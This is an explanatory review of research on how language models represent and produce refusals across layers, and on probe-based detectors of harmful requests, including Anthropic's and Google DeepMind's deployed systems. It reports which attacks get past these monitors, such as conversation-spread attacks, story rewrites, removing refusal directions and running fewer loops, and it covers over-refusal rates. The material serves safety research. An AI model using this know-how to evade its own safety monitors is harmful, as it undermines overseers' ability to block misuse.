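Xu and colleagues used the rule to study why three models that accept both text and images refuse harmful text far more often than harmful images. They collected about 20,500 harmful images and had another model caption them, so that each image had a text with roughly the same meaning. For pictures of guns, Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a toxic reply 86.9% of the time when given the caption and 5.7% when given the image. The figures for LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B were 51.9% and 2.0%.

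Attention from the last position to the harmful words of the text was also strongest at the layers where apologies rose fastest. Blocking attention to those words, five layers at a time, reduced refusals most at these layers. Xu and colleagues found that the states for an image and its caption did not match well enough at these layers, and argue that the layers therefore fail to detect the harmful content of the image. Training that brought image states closer to those of related texts made the models refuse harmful images more often, without any safety training on images.

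The prompt in the localisation experiment included an instruction to reply "Sorry but I cannot" if the input was toxic. The layers identified in the experiment may therefore be where a model carries out that instruction, and a model that refuses without being told to might do so at a different depth. The blocking experiment is better evidence than the readout alone, because it shows that the refusals depended on information reaching those layers.

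### Harmful content behind a safe reply

An earlier layer may also favour an answer that the full model would refuse to give. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, tested this in Llama 2 13B chat, which has 40 layers. For the first generated token, they passed the state after an earlier layer to the end of the network, skipping the layers in between. They report that harmful information can remain readable in earlier layers even when the ordinary output is safe, and that safeguards act in later layers.

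The test used 100 harmful requests that another model had reworded to be less obvious. Layer 25 had the highest response rate, 40%. The rate was 55% when a request counted as answered if any tested layer after 13 produced an answer. The paper concludes that safeguards at different layers stop different requests.

The model answered 39% of the requests without any shortcut, and the best layer was hardly better overall. The 55% comes from allowing many attempts per request, so sampling the full model equally often would be a fairer baseline. Because the shortcut supplied only the first token, some of the additional answers may have occurred because the response didn't open with a refusal, rather than because a harmful answer was already present at the earlier layer.

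In *DANGERLENS* (October 2026), Yang, Yan and colleagues return to what lies behind safe replies with a more controlled design. They trained one of two copies of the same model on 1,000 harmful answers, then gave both copies identical safety training. They ran this experiment three times on each of three Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. After the safety training, all the models answered fewer than 1% of HarmBench's harmful requests on average.

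To compare the copies internally, Yang and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens at four positions in each model's own reply to 800 prompts. They used a language model to judge the 20 leading words at every layer and position, and they counted the words that named a harmful goal or a means to it. At all three model sizes, the copies with earlier harmful training had slightly more of these words between 45% and 90% of the network's depth. The difference was near zero in the first layer and grew in the middle and later layers. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it peaked at 0.255 words per list of 20, around the middle layers.

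The result depends considerably on the readout. The table gives the average difference in dangerous words per list, from one training run for each size.

| Readout | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens, fitted to each copy | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
| Logit lens | −0.006 | 0.052 | 0.035 |
| Jacobian lens, fitted to the original model | 0.136 | 0.302 | 0.242 |

With the logit lens, the difference disappears in the smallest model and shrinks by more than half in the others. Fitting a separate lens to each copy could create a difference, but using the same lens for both made the difference larger (third row), so separate fitting does not explain it.

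The differences are still small, roughly one additional dangerous word per ten lists with the first lens. In the 7-billion-parameter model, two of the eight harm categories showed the opposite difference. The two copies also wrote their own refusals, so differences in wording could affect the states at later positions in the reply. In a human check, 107 of 110 explicit danger terms were judged relevant to their prompts, but the check did not cover whether each term named a means of harm or a warning against it.

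When Yang and colleagues trained the copies on 200 new harmful examples, HarmBench success rose by 4 to 12 points more in the copies with earlier harmful training. After 1,000 examples, this difference had almost vanished in the 4-billion-parameter model. Copies with similar refusal rates can therefore differ in how easily further training undoes their refusals, though the study does not show that the words in the readout cause this difference.

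### Refusal after a chain of thought

Models that reason before they reply usually begin with a plan or an analysis, so it may be hard to predict a refusal from the first word. Developers can train a model to reason explicitly about safety. In deliberative alignment, a stronger model receives safety policies and writes a chain of thought about a request, followed by a reply. A weaker model then learns to produce both without seeing the policies.

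Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in this way. After this training, safety depended on more than a refusal in the first few words, but the models still gave some unsafe replies. Many requests that got an unsafe reply on one attempt got safe replies on more than half of eight attempts. For such requests, whether the model refuses depends on the words it samples while reasoning as well as on the prompt.

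At the last token of the reply, the states of the trained and original models were more similar for unsafe replies than for safe ones. Choosing the reply, out of eight, whose state at layer 12 was least similar to the original model's lowered the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. It also lowered scores on mathematics by 8% and general knowledge by 11%. Middle layers worked best. The results show that habits from before the training remain detectable at that depth. Because the method uses only completed replies, it cannot be used to identify when during the reasoning the model turned towards an unsafe answer.

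*ShallowDefend* (2026) deliberately keeps the decision in one place by training a model to write an assessment and then a decision token that governs the rest of the reply. The trained model diverged from an unaligned one throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision token and less afterwards. A readout at the final prompt position would miss most of this process.

The signal can also remain available after a reply has started. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and read the hidden states there. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to separate as the reply grew longer, and the states at these tokens separated them much more clearly than the state at the last word the model had written. This adds to the earlier evidence that template tokens gather information relevant to refusal. To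 find the layer where refusal becomes fixed in a reasoning model, researchers would therefore have to check positions throughout the reasoning, especially the point where the final reply begins.

### What the prediction layer can change

The prediction layer applies the same matrix to every state, so it cannot separate two requests that reach it with the same state, but it can determine how large a difference between states is required for a refusal. Before safety training, the invented model's final state was (1, 0) for the harmful prompt and (1, −1) for the harmless one, and it answered both. Changing only the prediction layer's vector for "Sorry" from (0, 1) to (1.5, 1) raises the probability of "Sorry" to 0.62 for the harmful prompt and to 0.18 for the harmless one. The model now refuses only the harmful request, using a difference that its hidden layers already produced.

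Real safety training could in principle work this way, but Zong and colleagues' weight exchanges suggest it does not have to. The RealSafe hybrid with aligned MLP weights kept the base model's prediction layer and still refused most of the prompts. Copying only $W_U$ and the final normalisation would test how well the prediction layer can produce refusals by itself.

In ordinary use, a model applies the prediction layer only to the state after the final hidden layer. Zhou and colleagues also applied it to states after middle layers, and the negative words they found are their translation of those states. The model's later layers use the states themselves, including the parts that no word describes.

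## Screening requests from an intermediate layer

A detector such as Latent Guard can screen requests by reading the hidden states that a chat model already computes. This avoids running a guard model, a second language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. The detector can also pick up differences that the chat model's output doesn't show.

*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, September 2026) gives an example of such a difference. The study concerns agents, which are language models that act through tools such as file systems and payment services. Jiao and Anderson compared pairs of records in which an agent exchanged the same messages and took the same final action, but in one record the description of the tool lacked information, which made the call unsafe. The outputs of three guard models identified the unsafe record no better than chance, but a difference-of-means direction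 ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly inside the guard models and up to 98% inside general-purpose models. The direction did little better than chance when the missing information belonged to a tool that the agent never called, so it wasn't just detecting missing text.

### Counting votes from the early layers

In August 2024, Zhao, Dou and Huang proposed EEG-Defender (EEG stands for "early exit generation"). They had noticed that successful jailbreak prompts resemble refused harmful requests in the early layers and become more like harmless requests in later ones.

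To test this, they trained a classifier at each layer on ToxicChat, using harmless messages and harmful ones that the model refused. They then applied the classifiers to harmful messages that the model had not refused. In Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, accuracy was above 80% up to layer 12 of 32 and lower in later layers. The test seems to have included only harmful messages, so it provides little evidence of how often the classifiers would flag harmless ones.

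The detector itself reads the final prompt position. For each layer it stores two class averages, one for refused harmful prompts and one for harmless prompts. If the state of a new prompt has a higher cosine with the refused average, that layer counts as one harmful vote:

$$c_\ell=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\cos(h^\ell,\mu^\ell_{\text{refused}})>\cos(h^\ell,\mu^\ell_{\text{harmless}})\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{refuse if }\sum_{\ell=1}^{24}c_\ell>t$$

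The sum covers the first 75% of the layers (24 of 32). The threshold $t$ is 11 for Llama 2 and 12 for Vicuna and Guanaco. Vicuna therefore refuses a request with 13 harmful votes, even if each vote is narrow. Latent Guard also compares states with class averages, but it averages the differences in cosine similarity, so a clear result at one layer can outweigh several narrow ones.

Zhao, Dou and Huang tested the detector on jailbreak prompts built with ten methods from 50 harmful questions, and on 300 harmless prompts.

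| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, EEG-Defender | Harmless prompts answered, undefended | Harmless prompts answered, EEG-Defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 87.3% | 8.4% | 95.7% | 89.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 27.1% | 5.7% | 94.3% | 92.3% |
| Guanaco-7B | 67.7% | 10.0% | 90.0% | 83.3% |

Attack success fell by 90% in Vicuna, 79% in Llama 2 and 85% in Guanaco. But Vicuna and Guanaco each answered 20 fewer of the 300 harmless prompts, and Llama 2 answered 6 fewer. On a separate part of ToxicChat, the Llama 2 version caught 96% of harmful messages, but about four in ten of the messages it flagged were harmless.

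The defence also worked less well against PAIR, which uses another language model to reword a request repeatedly. PAIR still succeeded 40% of the time in Llama 2 and 30% in Vicuna. The attack prompts were not adapted to the detector, so the results don't cover an attacker who tries to keep the number of harmful votes low.

A few examples suggest that the detector responds to more than the style of a jailbreak prompt. A request for a bot that spreads disinformation, followed by a nonsensical suffix, got 20 votes in Vicuna. Replacing the disinformation with "inspiration and news" lowered the count to 7. In Llama 2, a similar change lowered the count from 19 to 10, barely low enough for the model to answer.

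#### Whether the early advantage is general

The advantage of early layers may partly reflect the choice of models. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that Llama 2's hidden states at the final prompt position do not group by refusal until the late layers. In earlier layers, a jailbreak prompt that the model goes on to answer can still look like a harmful request, whereas in late layers it looks more like a harmless one. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, the grouping by refusal appears early, so an early-layer detector might have less of an advantage.

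This is an inference, because the EEG-Defender experiments included neither Llama 3 nor Qwen2. The results for Vicuna and Guanaco can't confirm or reject it, since both are fine-tuned Llama models. The advantage was also fairly small in Vicuna. Including every layer raised average attack success by 5% when the threshold was adjusted so that the model still answered about 90% of harmless prompts.

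### What stopping early saves

Reading the hidden states adds almost no computation. By a common estimate, a model performs two operations per parameter for each token, or about 14 billion for a model with 7 billion parameters. Comparing one state with two averages at each of 24 layers takes fewer than a million. Zhao, Dou and Huang estimate that screening adds 8.4%, but their formula counts each layer as one operation per number in the hidden state, which greatly understates the model's own computation.

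Stopping the model early is a different kind of saving, and it depends on which model the detector reads. If the detector reads the model that will answer, every harmless request still has to go through all the layers. EEG-Defender flagged about 7.5% of the ToxicChat test messages. Llama 2 needs 12 harmful votes to refuse, so the detector can stop after layer 12 at the earliest. Skipping the other 20 layers for flagged messages would save at most

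$$0.075\times\frac{20}{32}\approx 4.7\%$$

of the work of processing prompts. It would also save the work of writing replies to those messages.

A separate guard model can stop early for every request. Jiao and Anderson's detector, TACIT, works this way. It runs the complete record of an agent's actions through an unmodified Qwen3-4B, whichever model the agent used, and applies a logistic probe to the states of one layer. On the data used to choose the layer, macro-F1 peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 of 36 and was 79.0 at the last layer. The layers have the same structure and need about the same amount of computation, so removing the last 14 would save about 39% of the total.

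The 39% saving is probably more valuable than the gain in accuracy, which is only 1.9 points. Some of that gain may be luck, because layer 22 was the best of many layers on those data. The 95% confidence interval for the probe's average score on the test data was ±1.9 points. Dropping the layers after layer 22 would still make sense if layer 22 were only as good as layer 36. However, the 39% is a calculation, and Jiao and Anderson did not report the speed of the shortened model.

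TACIT saves time by not writing out its verdict. It took 40 milliseconds per record. Qwen3Guard-4B, a guard model of about the same size, took 215 milliseconds because it generates about 13 tokens for each verdict. AgentDoG-4B, which generates two, took 53 milliseconds.

TACIT's lead in accuracy depends heavily on training with data from the benchmarks used to test it. After training on parts of six benchmarks, the probe averaged 80.7 on the remaining parts, compared with 62.3 for the best existing guard, AgentDoG. When the researchers left each benchmark out of training in turn, the probe averaged 62.6 and AgentDoG 61.1. Probes on ordinary requests similarly lost accuracy on unseen collections.

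### One layer or several

A version of TACIT that selects the most informative numbers from every layer and combines them scored 86.2 on the six benchmarks, 5.5 points above the probe on the best single layer. Its lead was 3.1 points when each benchmark was left out in turn. The combined version has about 3 million trainable parameters, compared with 5,121 for the probe, so part of the improvement may come from the more flexible classifier, as with SIREN.

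Combining layers doesn't rule out stopping early, either. Using only the layers up to 22, the combined version of TACIT still scored 85.3.

Liu, He and colleagues also combine signals from different depths in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). Their detector, Sentinel, has fewer than 5 million parameters, and they tested it on seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It missed half as many harmful prompts as the models' own refusals did, and its accuracy stayed above 94% under adversarial attacks. These results support reading hidden states, including in models larger than most in this field. They don't show how much combining depths helps, because the baseline was the models' refusals rather than a single-layer probe.

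*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, provides the most direct comparison. The researchers trained probes on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain such help. They set every probe to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, so all the probes had the same false-alarm rate on these conversations. A probe on all layers let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse.

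In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) kept the layer fixed and varied how a probe combines token positions. They read layer 48 of the 64 layers in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct while the model wrote its replies. A probe on the latest token detected 61.8% of harmful replies, while one that averaged its scores over a moving window of tokens detected 91.3%, with fewer false alarms. Comparing a single-layer detector with a multi-layer one can therefore mislead if the two also combine tokens differently.

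When screening uses the states of the model that writes the reply, there is little reason to leave out any layers, because the model computes them all anyway. With a separate guard model, each additional layer requires more computation on every request, and TACIT's results suggest that the last third of the layers adds little.

### Probes in deployed systems

#### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 begins with a linear probe that reads the states of all layers after every token, including those in the reply. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, such a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters.

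Reading the reply matters because some attackers hide the request. They may scatter its words through computer code and ask the model to reassemble them, or have the model use harmless words in place of chemical names.

The training data label only the whole exchange, which causes a problem for a probe that runs after every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless words, and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for the shared beginning. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over 16 tokens, giving $\bar z_t$, and weight the training error at each position by

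$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

A position with a score of −3 then counts about 400 times less than one with a score of 3. Training therefore penalizes the probe very little for giving the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange a low score, but heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. Averaging over 16 tokens also prevents one unusual token from raising an alarm. Each change improved the probe, and using both worked best.

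The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than a separate classifier did, so the system doesn't refuse requests based on the probe alone. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores. The probe and the classifier make partly different mistakes, so the combination catches more attacks than either does alone.

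Anthropic ran the system on live traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which records a system's decisions without enforcing them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so at most 0.05% of traffic was wrongly flagged. The system used about one-fortieth of the computation of an earlier system that ran a large classifier on every exchange.

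Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to find weaknesses in the system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. No attack worked on all eight. An earlier two-stage system without a probe had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. That rate would give about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so finding one isn't good evidence that the new system is more robust. Experts outside the paid programme found attacks on the earlier system that worked on all eight questions, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

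#### Google DeepMind's probes for cyber misuse

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read a single layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini products. The published error rates come from test collections, so they don't measure how the deployed probes perform on live traffic.

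Probes failed most strikingly on long prompts. A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can easily miss a short request inside a large body of code. If 20 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and 900,000 tokens of code score −1 each, the average is still almost exactly −1. A probe that uses the highest token score finds the request, but one of the 900,000 code tokens may well also score high by chance. One probe of this kind gave false alarms on 82% of ordinary long prompts.

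As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues average the scores within windows of 10 tokens, giving more weight to tokens that the probe has learned to treat as relevant, and then take the highest average. The table shows the percentage of prompts misclassified by this rolling probe, by an averaging probe and by Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to act as a guard.

| Test prompts | Averaging probe | Rolling probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
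|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary short prompts | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless: ordinary long prompts | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Harmless: short security questions | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Harmless: security conversations | 8.2 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| Attacks: short prompts | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks: long prompts | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks: conversations | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Attacks: known jailbreak methods | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
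| Attacks: rewritten as stories | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The rolling probe nearly solved the problem with long prompts without being trained on any. Training another type of probe on long prompts gave similar overall accuracy but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The rolling probe still missed about a quarter of attacks spread over a conversation and more than 40% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

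Google DeepMind also tested a two-stage system that uses only the probe when its score is very high or very low, and sends the remaining prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone. A combination of the two can also have a lower error than Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost, presumably by sending it even fewer prompts. The confidence intervals overlap considerably, so the lower cost is better established than the lower error.

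### Testing a detector before relying on it

Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so a detector needs a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a detector catches 90 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags almost 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged requests is harmful. At 0.05%, it flags about 500 harmless requests, and roughly one in six flagged requests is harmful. A detector with a high AUROC may still miss many harmful requests at such a low false-alarm rate.

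The false-alarm rate can also be much higher on new data than on the data used to set the threshold. Guan and colleagues set thresholds to give 5% false alarms on one set of replies and then measured the rate on another. It was 19.0% for a probe that averages all tokens, 12.2% for the rolling probe and 5.6% for Qwen3Guard. The averaging probe caught slightly more harmful replies than Qwen3Guard (98.6% against 96.8%), but its false-alarm rate was more than three times as high.

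A single average over all test prompts can hide serious failures, such as the averaging probe's 99% miss rate on long attacks. Kramár and colleagues therefore report each kind of prompt separately. They choose thresholds using different kinds of data from those in the final test, and weight false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Other uses may need different weights, which is another reason to publish the separate error rates.

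The attacks should include attempts to defeat the detector itself. Guan and colleagues used only attacks that were not adapted to their monitors, and the stories in Google DeepMind's test were single rewrites made without feedback from the probe. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't substantially reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Anthropic's test, in which people could keep trying against the complete system, is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

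A detector also needs retesting whenever the model changes. When Zhao, Dou and Huang used Llama 2's class averages to protect Vicuna, attack success rose from 8.4% to 20.3%, even though their version of Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2.

Finally, the test should measure what happens after an alarm. Guan and colleagues took a safety-trained model with 14 billion parameters whose refusals had weakened after further training on harmless data. Replacing each flagged reply with a refusal reduced attack success from 50.0% to 4.2% and raised over-refusal from 10.8% to 12.4%. To obtain the states for the probe, they ran the smaller model's replies through Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. This full pass through a larger model took much more computation than probing the answering model's own states would.

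## Models whose layers are not all alike

Most of the results so far give a location as a layer number, which relies on three properties of the standard design. First, every token goes through all the layers once, in the same order. Second, every token passes through the same weights within a layer. Third, each layer passes one hidden state per position to the next, and later layers receive no other information. Many recent models lack at least one of these properties.

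### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers have many MLPs, called experts, in place of one. A small router picks a few of them for each token, so the model can have many parameters while using only a fraction of them at a time. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, describe the usual form. If $x$ is the state that enters the experts of layer $\ell$, the router multiplies it by a matrix $R^\ell$ to get one score per expert, and the layer adds a weighted sum of the $k$ experts with the highest scores:

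$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(R^{\ell}x),\qquad m=\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top }k}p_e\,\mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}_e(x)$$

With four experts, $k=2$ and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the layer adds 0.5 times the first expert's output and 0.3 times the second's. The other two experts do not run. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers and runs 4 of 32 experts for each token, which allows 35,960 combinations per layer. Layer 12 may therefore process two tokens with entirely different MLP weights.

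Every position in a mixture-of-experts model still has one hidden state after each layer, so probes and steering work as they do in dense models. But to find the weights that produce a refusal, researchers have to determine which experts ran for each token and how much each contributed.

COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) traced refusal through gpt-oss-20b. According to the organisation's summary, probes separated harmful from harmless content with 91% accuracy by layer 7, but the decision to refuse settled only around layer 20. Steering could induce and suppress refusals most strongly at layers 12 to 17 and had no effect at the last layer.

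The 13-layer gap comes from comparing two different measures, and the summary does not define when a decision counts as settled. Wording alone might account for part of the 91%. gpt-oss-20b also reasons before it replies, so the layer where refusal settles may depend on how far its reasoning has progressed.

The summary also reports that the last layer reverses much of the safety signal. Harmfulness still seems to be readable there, since Uehara and colleagues classified BeaverTails examples about equally well from the same model's last layer, layer 24 (88.1%), and from layer 20 (87.4%).

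COAI Research also removed features that were active only on harmful prompts, and refusals disappeared. Adding the same features to harmless prompts had no effect. The features are therefore necessary for refusal but not sufficient. The summary does not link them to particular experts.

### Experts, attention or router

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, compared experts with attention in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. The model has 19 layers, numbered from 0, and all but the first have 128 experts, of which the router picks six. The harmfulness directions for English and five Indian languages were very similar at layer 11, with an average cosine of 0.90 between English and the others. The change in the hidden states that came with a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction and largest in the last layers.

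They estimated how much each sub-block contributed to the score $s$ of refusal words. If $a$ is the vector that a sub-block adds, the estimate is

$$a\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial a}$$

The last layer's experts contributed +9.5 and its attention −8.9, while every other layer contributed close to zero. By this estimate, the experts produce the refusal and the attention counteracts it.

The interventions support the finding about attention better than the one about experts. Halving the output of the last attention sub-block made the model refuse 54% of the malicious requests it had previously answered, and only 1 of 35 harmless ones. This change made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Doubling the output of the last layer's experts stopped the model from complying in half the cases, but this test had only six prompts and the replies were garbled.

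In gradient estimates for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model, a late expert block also promoted refusal and a late attention sub-block opposed it equally strongly. Amplifying the experts raised refusals by at most 24 points before the text broke down. The experts' role resembles the one that *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) describes for MLPs in ordinary models.

These results don't show which sub-block first detects harm, since all the earlier ones contribute to the state at layer 11. But the harmfulness direction influences refusal. Adding it at layer 10 for a single pass had no lasting effect on the output, while adding it at every generated token made Sarvam-30B refuse 65% of the malicious requests it had previously answered, compared with about 13% for random directions. The refusal direction did not reliably steer the model. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning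 Interact in Language Models* reports a similar result for the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, where the refusal direction separated prompts best but had unreliable effects.

Marbut and colleagues measured how much steering could weaken refusal in gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral-8x7B and OLMoE-1B-7B, using a direction from either the full hidden state or a single expert's output. On average, the single-expert direction had 78% of the full-state direction's effect when the search could choose the layer, and 54% when it had to use the layer that was best for the full state. The 78% is probably somewhat too high because it comes from the best of many candidates. An expert's output also depends on the state it receives, so it may partly pass on a refusal signal that earlier layers produced.

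Expert-level steering at the fixed layer recovered 46% of the full effect with a system prompt containing instructions to behave safely, and 76% without such a prompt. Marbut and colleagues suggest that experts hold the refusal behaviour learned in training, while attention brings in instructions from the prompt. They did not test this, which would require isolating attention's contribution.

The router chose some experts more often on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, but this difference hardly predicted how well an expert's direction would steer refusal (correlations of −0.35 to 0.32). These experts worked significantly better than randomly chosen ones only in gpt-oss-20b. A possible explanation comes from *SAFEx*, which divides safety-critical experts into a group that detects harmful content and a group that controls the response. Comparing harmful with harmless prompts may mostly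 identify the first group.

Routing also differs between languages. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer of Sarvam-30B whose use correlated most with harmfulness. The English list shared five to seven experts with each Indian language's list at layer 11, but at most two at the last layer. They suggest that this could explain why a model refuses a request in one language and answers it in another, but the evidence is a correlation. A more direct test would run a harmful prompt through the experts that the router picked for a matched harmless one, and neither study did this.

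### Models that mix two kinds of attention

Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token, which takes a lot of memory for long texts. Hybrid models therefore replace most of their attention sub-blocks with ones that need less memory. Several of the probing studies used a hybrid model, Qwen3.5. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), it repeats a pattern of three layers with Gated DeltaNet and one with full attention. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes a model with full attention in only every fourth layer.

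A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a matrix $S$ of fixed size and updates it at each token. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) describes the mechanism, which in simplified form is

$$S_t=\alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\big(I-\beta_t k_tk_t^{\top}\big)+\beta_t v_tk_t^{\top},\qquad o_t=S_tq_t$$

The number $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old content remains, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the new value $v_t$ replaces what the matrix stored for the key $k_t$. The layer then uses the query $q_t$ to read from the updated matrix.

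Probes still work on the hidden states of these models, but some other experiments can't be applied directly. For example, Xu and colleagues blocked attention to harmful words, but a Gated DeltaNet layer has no separate attention weight for each earlier word. Blocking a word there would mean preventing it from changing the layer's matrix.

The table gives Uehara and colleagues' average accuracy, in per cent, at nine of the 32 layers of Qwen3.5-9B.

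| Version | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 30 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 91.0 | 95.2 | 93.1 | 92.1 | 94.9 | 91.0 | 96.4 | 98.5 | 97.2 |
| Base | 95.6 | 94.9 | 92.8 | 93.8 | 95.6 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 | 94.2 |

If this model follows the family's pattern, every layer in the table except layer 30 has full attention. Layer 30 was the best in the instruction-tuned version but did slightly worse than its neighbours in the base version, so we can learn almost nothing from the profile about how the two kinds of layer differ. Measuring all four layers of each repeating group would help, especially if the probes read what each layer adds and not just the accumulated state.

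No published safety study seems to make this comparison. The nearest evidence is about how models retrieve information from a text. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the layers without full attention help build the query and that full attention then does the lookup. Information about harmfulness might reach the final prompt position in a similar way, but this is speculation. For hybrid models, a useful answer to "which layer?" has to include the kind of layer and how information about the request got there.

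Layer counts can also mean different things in different models. In Nemotron-H, attention, MLPs and a recurrent mechanism called Mamba-2 count as separate layers, so one layer corresponds to a sub-block of a standard layer. Zamba uses one attention block at many depths (*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, 2025), so the same attention weights have several layer numbers. Comparing fractional depths between such models and a standard one is therefore risky.

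### Models that repeat their layers

A recurrent-depth model applies the same block of weights several times. If $f$ is the block and $x$ the input, the state after each pass, or loop, is

$$h_{k+1}=f(h_k,x)$$

Ouro-1.4B has 24 layers and normally runs all of them four times. Layer 12 therefore runs four times in one computation, so you need both a loop number and a layer number to identify a location.

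In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) stopped such models after fewer loops. The table shows their results for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a version with extra reasoning training. All values are percentages, and the last column is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Loops | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given real help | Maths problems solved |
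|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6 | 17.3 | 62.2 | 30.8 |
| 2 | 70.5 | 6.2 | 20.5 | 69.2 |
| 3 | 85.7 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 87.3 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 77.5 |

With two loops instead of four, the model kept most of its maths ability but helped with harmful requests about five times as often. A probe could already detect harmfulness after one loop, with an AUROC of 0.967 compared with 0.986 at the end. One loop is a complete pass through 24 layers, which makes this early detection less surprising.

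The safety figures exclude incoherent answers. After one loop, only 98 of 260 answers to harmful prompts were coherent, so that row is uncertain, but after two loops 99% were. The larger Ouro-2.6B-Thinking answered 96% of the harmful prompts coherently after one loop, and its rate of harmful help at that point rose from 3.5% to 34.4%.

Azizi and colleagues conclude that the later loops turn recognition into refusal. Removing a refusal direction from Ouro-1.4B at full depth supports this, since it cut refusals of harmful prompts from 95% to 13%. But all loops use the same weights, so no layer's weights are used only for recognition or only for refusal. The loops differ in the state that the weights receive. To find out which loop matters for a change made by safety training, one could apply the changed weights in a single loop and the original weights in the others.

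Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* that Ouro models gave fewer harmful answers to plain requests as the number of loops grew, but that jailbreak prompts could succeed more often. In the 2.6-billion-parameter model, jailbreaks succeeded most often at three loops. Testing a model at its usual number of loops therefore does not establish that it is safe at other loop counts.

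Varying the number of loops during training can reduce the problem. With ordinary safety training, a model running few loops became safe only by refusing 86.5% of harmless requests. When Azizi and colleagues varied the number of loops, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests at one loop was 40 percentage points, compared with 12 for ordinary training.

### Early exits and skipped layers

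An early-exit model can produce its output from an intermediate layer to save computation. In the design that Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, examined, the exit at layer $k$ has its own small network $g_k$ in front of the shared prediction matrix:

$$p^{(k)}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(g_k(h^k)\,W_U\big)$$

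Training makes each exit imitate the output of the full model. An exit differs from intermediate readout because $g_k$ contains a complete Transformer layer, which could itself turn a harmfulness signal into a refusal. Two Llama models differed considerably in how robust their shallow exits were to jailbreak prompts. It therefore matters which exits such a system uses and whether the model refuses reliably at each of them.

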